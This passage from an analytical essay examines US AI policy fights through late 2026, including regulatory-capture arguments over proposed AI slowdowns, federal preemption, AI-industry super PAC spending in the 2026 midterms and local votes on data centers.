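Axios described one signatory, Brendan Steinhauser, as a conservative anti-AI activist. He runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which Woolf describes as a nonprofit that favors a cautious approach and worries about both present harms and extinction. Many accelerationists would consider him a doomer, but the other signatories had no need to use the label.

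The demand did not lead the left and right to agree on a plan. Straight Arrow News contrasted Bannon with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas progressive. Casar wants Congress to write limits on the companies and pay regulators to enforce them, while Bannon wants to work through the president.

Then, on July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call.

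Trump and Sacks replied with the words "panic", "hoax" and "regulatory capture". Taken literally, the first two are incompatible, because people in a panic believe their own warnings and people perpetrating a hoax don't. Companies can capture their regulator whether or not the danger is real. But all three terms, like "doomer", let a listener avoid considering the proposal itself.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He also wanted a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

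### The capture argument

Sacks's charge has a stronger version than the one usually made on social media. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. In AI, fixed compliance costs would favor large developers. If audits, evaluators and lawyers cost every developer $30 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $30 billion and half the revenue of a start-up with sales of $60 million. The regulator will also need people who understand frontier models, and most such people work or have worked for the companies it regulates.

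A compulsory slowdown could be worth even more to the leading companies. They are in an expensive race that none of them can leave on its own. If the government makes everyone slow down, each saves money without losing its place, whereas an agreement among the companies to slow down would look a lot like a cartel. A chief executive may sincerely fear his own product and still, without noticing, prefer the remedy that suits his shareholders, which makes him both the Baptist and the bootlegger in Bruce Yandle's story.

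A rule isn't bad just because a company gains from it. If racing is dangerous, an honest executive and a cynical one will ask for the same rule, so it has to be judged by its text rather than their motives. A law can spare small companies its heaviest duties, as SB 53 did. Amodei's waiting period would bind whichever company first built a much stronger model, so at least in the short run it would burden the leader most.

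That answer doesn't fully clear the companies. They have supported disclosure and testing much more than liability for the harm their models cause, which is roughly what one would expect if they were acting out of self-interest. Asking for rules that were expensive for them but cheap for their smaller rivals would be better evidence of good faith.

Preemption is open to the same charge. A federal law that cancels state rules and puts nothing in their place benefits the companies it frees from regulation, and Sacks was one of preemption's main promoters. The Trichordist accused Sacks, a billionaire investor, of having a large personal stake in the outcome. Bannon has made a similar point, and his list of the people driving unregulated AI began with Altman, Musk, Amodei and Sacks. Sacks considers Amodei a fearmonger who wants too much regulation, but Bannon sees both men as members of the same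 oligarchy.

Some critics closer to the left distrust executives who warn of doom because they see the warnings as advertising. Roger McNamee, an investor who became a critic of Silicon Valley, told Woolf that companies trying to raise trillions of dollars must make their technology look revolutionary, and that "this is why they started talking about p-doom", the probability of an AI catastrophe. He doesn't see how statistics on stored data could lead to extinction, except perhaps through mass unemployment and revolution. That view has become harder to defend as models have become more capable, but his suspicion of the motive doesn't depend on it. The researchers who answered the pause letter in 2023 had also thought that talk of powerful digital minds was advertising.

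Sacks and some of his fiercest opponents agree that the executives' warnings are self-serving. Sacks concludes that Congress should leave the companies alone, while the critics on the left conclude that it should regulate them without taking their advice. This may be the clearest case in which a hostile label could block a coalition, because it discredits the executives among people who want strict rules anyway. The label's effect is hard to separate from that of Trump's opposition, though. He was unwilling to sign a law, so a friendlier reception on the left would probably not have produced one in 2026.

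### Federal law in early December 2026

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI proposals in Congress by mid-September, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate than before but had no quick path to a vote.

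By early December, Congress still had not passed a law overriding state AI laws or a general safety law for frontier models. Trump's order remained the administration's main tool against the states. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were the closest thing the country had to national rules, because the largest developers can't easily build one model for California and another for everywhere else.

Any bill that both chambers have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. This applies to the Great American AI Act and to the bills from Hawley, Sanders and Blackburn. To avoid starting over, supporters of preemption would have to attach it to one of the few must-pass bills left before then, a method that failed twice in 2025.

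## Labels and money in the 2026 midterm elections

The midterms of November 3, 2026 were the first general election in which groups formed around AI policy spent heavily, and Democrats won control of the Congress that meets in January 2027. Donors and candidates had to choose words for voters who had never heard of e/acc. Their choices show which labels they thought voters would understand, though they may have been wrong.

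"Doomer" and "accelerationist" seem to have played almost no part in the 2026 midterms. The attacks that reached voters were about data centers and money, such as the nickname "Data Center Darline" or the charge that a billionaire was trying to buy a state.

Journalists used different names for the two sides. *Transformer*, whose campaign finance tracker Gage uses, calls them "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", which is close to how each side describes itself. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh 2026, *Newsweek*) calls them AI "boosters" and "skeptics", although much of the "skeptic" money came from Anthropic, an AI company. *Time*'s summary of *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) mentions "pro-acceleration groups". A *Politico* article that Gage cites credited "AI doomers" with winning 2026.

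### Who paid

The four groups that matter most all worked through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates.

| Group | Main backers | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws |
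| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to a linked nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million | Binding safety rules for AI companies |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees, a teachers' union and a professors' association | Make AI money politically toxic |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | Make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry |

Leading the Future supported Democrats through an arm called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. Public First's equivalents were Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. None of these names indicates that the money came from a dispute over AI.

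Public filings show only part of where the money came from and where it went. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not be used on elections. The nonprofit that received it put about $24 million into three super PACs and does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders can't tell whose money that was. The Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that two super PACs on the other side, American Mission and Think Big, had sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations that gave mail centers as their addresses (Bloomberg Government, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026). The center says this hides which firms made the advertisements.

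### $72.3 million or $250 million?

The two totals most often quoted after the election cover different groups. Gage's $72.3 million, from Transformer's tracker on November 6, includes only AI groups. The $250 million, from the technology writer Molly White, also includes the cryptocurrency industry. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) divides it into $170.5 million from crypto groups and $79 million from AI groups.

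The two counts for AI differ by $6.7 million. Late filings can't explain the difference, because White's higher figure is three days older. The trackers probably define "AI groups" differently. Final reports were due on December 3 and may change both totals slightly.

A third figure, larger than either AI count, comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), which found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. Adding these donations to the spending would count money twice, once when it was given and again when it paid for advertisements. Some of the money also went unspent, as Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

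By Transformer's count, the "pro-safety" side spent $44.4 million and the "pro-innovation" side $27.9 million. These totals contradict the picture of a wealthy industry outspending a few worried researchers, though much of the safety money also came from the industry.

### Advertisements that left out AI

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's money paid for one advertisement praising Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA" and another calling Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". In Texas, Public First's super PACs supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred with opposite messages about Trump. None of the four advertisements mentioned AI.

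Earlier in the year, The Texas Tribune (2026) also reported that most advertisements by AI super PACs in the Texas primaries did not explicitly mention AI, although many of the candidates signaled support for it on their websites. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and crypto groups in Illinois only occasionally alluded to their industries and instead promised to fight the Trump administration.

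Donors on both sides had every reason to test what works, and they concluded that party loyalty would win more votes for their candidates than anything about AI. This is good evidence that partisan cues are stronger than movement labels. A Republican primary voter in Texas can tell whom to like from "MAGA warrior" but not from "pro-innovation".

A label that didn't appear in an ad can't have influenced the ad's viewers, but it may have influenced the candidates, who generally know who is paying to help them. A House member who received half a million dollars' worth of advertising from a "pro-innovation" network, or who fears that a rival will get the same amount, has a reason to think about that network when an AI bill comes up.

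### The race that everyone noticed

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, by Sledge's count. They spent $21.3 million of this on Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. Leading the Future spent to defeat him, and Public First spent roughly twice as much to elect him. Other counts of the spending on Bores go as high as $27 million (Rogelberg 2026).

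His opponents did use labels. Think Big called his legislation "ideological and politically motivated", and the investor Joe Lonsdale accused him of wanting to "slow us down, and make us lose to China", as Common Dreams reported. Lonsdale was in effect calling him a "decel" without using the slang term.

Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, and Lasher opened his remarks to the two big AI companies by noting their "unusual interest" in the seat. The result was awkward for both sides. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for Encode, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. If so, being the industry's enemy helped him more than $8 million of hostile advertising hurt him. But Public First was spending about $15 million on his behalf at the time, which could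 explain the rise just as well.

Dean Ball, who had written of a "doomer echo chamber" in Sacramento and was about to join OpenAI, thought Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores. The network had attacked Bores, the safety camp's favorite candidate, and helped to elect Lasher, whose policy was worse for the industry because he favors a moratorium on data centers and Bores does not. Ball hoped "the AI-optimist side of this gets its act together", according to a press report that Encode AI reproduces. Sorting candidates into doomers and accelerationists can easily lead to this mistake, because those labels don't indicate a candidate's position on data centers.

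In its statement on the night, Leading the Future did not mention Bores but promised to support candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". By the summer of 2026, few people in AI politics openly opposed guardrails. Public First was also calling for them, and the union-backed group that wanted to make Leading the Future's money a liability for candidates had "Guardrails" in its name.

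### "Data Center Darline" and other names

The most successful label of the general election was probably the nickname Annie Andrews gave Darline Graham, the Republican she defeated in South Carolina's Senate race. The AI industry spent more on Graham than on any other candidate in a competitive general election, and the money made the nickname easier to believe. Reported totals range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million, with the higher figure from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

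The nickname needed no explanation because it connected a person on the ballot to something people could see from the road. "Accelerationist Darline" would have needed explaining. Still, Democrats also won Senate seats in Iowa, Kansas and Texas that year, so Andrews might have won with a less effective nickname or without one.

Other Democrats made similar attacks without using a nickname. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, cites an analysis finding that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers. Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio partly by attacking Jon Husted's support for data center expansion, and Merchant reports that even Republicans admitted the attack had worked. In Texas, Elon Musk spent $212 million on the Republican, Ken Paxton. Paxton's opponent, James Talarico, won after telling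 voters that a billionaire, "even a trillionaire", was trying to buy the state.

The clearest test of "AI money" as a label was in Los Angeles, where Angela Gonzales Torres, running from the left, defeated the Democratic incumbent, Jimmy Gomez, after repeatedly attacking him over Leading the Future's support. This is the one race in which a swing from Republicans to Democrats cannot explain the result. She may still have won for other reasons, since a challenger from the left disagrees with an incumbent about much besides AI.

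On the industry's side, the group Alliance for a Better Future bought an advertisement in Kansas that praised AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". The advertisement named two famous Democrats, whom a conservative audience already disliked, rather than warning about doomers. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) notes that the group's candidate, Republican Senator Roger Marshall, lost. However, the group spent only $81,000 on the race, too little to show whether the message works.

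Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, won the San Francisco House seat that Nancy Pelosi, an opponent of that bill, had held for decades. Public First's Democratic arm supported him. Two years earlier, San Francisco investors had mocked his allies as effective altruists and doomers. But the city was always going to elect a Democrat, and many of its voters know Wiener better for his housing laws. His win is evidence that a candidate can win despite the label in a friendly city, but it doesn't show how the label would affect a race in Ohio.

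### Data centers on the ballot

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, nearly 20 of them in Ohio, and went against the industry on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Some measures were outright bans, including one that Edgewater, Florida, wrote into its city charter. Others were milder, such as the one in Perry, Ohio, that put financial and operating limits on companies seeking tax breaks.

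Two months before the vote, TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates* reported that Trump had warned that communities that turned data centers away would end up "backwards and poor". This was a label of sorts for voters, and it evidently persuaded few of them.

A ballot measure has no candidate or party label, so these results are better evidence of how voters view AI than any of the Senate races. But the towns that voted are not representative of the country, because measures reach the ballot where a project is planned or feared and someone is angry enough to organize. Towns that were happy to have a data center had no reason to vote on one. The 40 to 1 record therefore exaggerates how united the country is, although polls on data centers point the same way.

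Members of Congress are much more divided by party over data centers than voters are. *Newsweek* scored each member from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), and Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Andrews could use the nickname because many voters in a conservative state disagreed with their own party's politicians on the issue, and they could use the term "data center" to say so without adopting a movement's name or beliefs.

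### "Populist" and "pro-human"

Gage maps the left-wing AI Populists and the right-wing MAGA Populists as separate factions but calls both populists, and she describes the data center votes as a win for a "populist horseshoe", in which the far ends of politics bend toward each other. The speakers and guests at a Washington event on September 15, 2026 included Sanders, Bannon, the actor Ashley Judd, AI researchers and Bores, who had been defeated three months earlier (Janssen, 2026, *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, *The New Republic*).

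The Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the 2023 pause letter, hosted the event and called it the Pro-Human Assembly. The name was shrewd because a senator can attend a pro-human event without being a doomer or a populist or joining any group, while an opponent has to explain why he isn't pro-human. It also helped the safety camp bring together people who distrust one another's parties, on a larger scale than it had under the label "AI safety".

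The two sides agreed that a few very rich executives have too much power over AI and that government should restrain them. Sanders told the companies' chiefs to stop "pouring hundreds of millions of dollars into super PACs". Representative Greg Casar got the loudest applause of the House members who spoke when he said, "We ban AI systems that are too powerful for humans to control". His proposal is close to the 2025 statement on superintelligence that Bannon had signed.

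They disagreed about who should impose the restraints. Sanders and Casar looked to Congress, and Bannon to the president. A statute would also bind the next president, whereas the strictness of an approval system run from the White House would depend on who was president. That is a large difference for Sanders, a left-wing senator who considers Trump an oligarch's friend. Janssen found a real appetite for taking on the companies but no clear path to action, and the members of Congress who spoke disagreed about how to regulate.

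Seven weeks later, the alliance did not carry over to candidates. Nine of the ten politicians that the two left-populist groups targeted were Republicans. Public First had spent money supporting Republicans who might share the MAGA base's worries about Big Tech, and most of those candidates lost. People who voted together against a data center on a local measure could still vote for opposite parties on the same ballot.

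### What the records measure

After the election, Gage credited the left populists with going "11 for 11" against their targets. Both groups had targeted Husted, so the eleven defeats involved ten people. Gage warns that most of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Before the vote, Shultz (2026) wrote in *Hard Reset Predicts 11 Crucial Midterm Races* that it would almost certainly go badly for Republicans because Trump was so unpopular.

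If a Democrat had a 90% chance of beating each of the nine Republicans on the list, whatever the groups did, all nine Republicans would lose about 39% of the time (0.9 to the ninth power). That assumes the races were independent. In fact, the national mood affects them all, so the chance of all nine losing through luck and good timing would be higher.

The candidates Gage lists for the two big networks, excluding Leading the Future's safe seats, allow a rough comparison between party and label.

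| Backed by | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First ("pro-safety") | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Leading the Future ("pro-innovation") | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |

Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose is right for 12 of the 13 candidates, compared with 8 for guessing that the "pro-safety" candidates would win and the "pro-innovation" ones would lose. The usual pairing of party and label was reversed in Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won. Thirteen candidates are too few to prove much, and the networks didn't choose them at random, but the results give very little support to the theory that voters were rewarding safety or punishing innovation as such.

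Safe seats distort the record in the other direction. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to CNBC. That record is less impressive given which races the group entered. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The crypto industry's main network, Fairshake, claimed victory in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Groups back likely winners partly to reward allies and partly because a high win rate frightens legislators.

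Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology lobby Chamber of Progress, replied that this was the lowest figure for the five issues listed. Merchant, a fierce critic of the industry, thinks lobbyists are playing the issue down to protect themselves, but even he says the economy and anger at Trump came first for most people. Voters will also call many things major factors when a pollster reads them out.

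Politicians have started to act on the results before this is settled. On November 5, Sean Spicer, Trump's former press secretary, wrote in the *Washington Examiner* that his party had lost the argument over AI and should write Trump's AI accord into law before 2028 (Spicer, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, 2026). He thought Republicans had lost ground on "AI safety", the term that Trump's own officials had been removing from government buildings a year earlier. Tomorrow Together has announced a new effort to shape what Democrats offer voters on AI in 2028, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).
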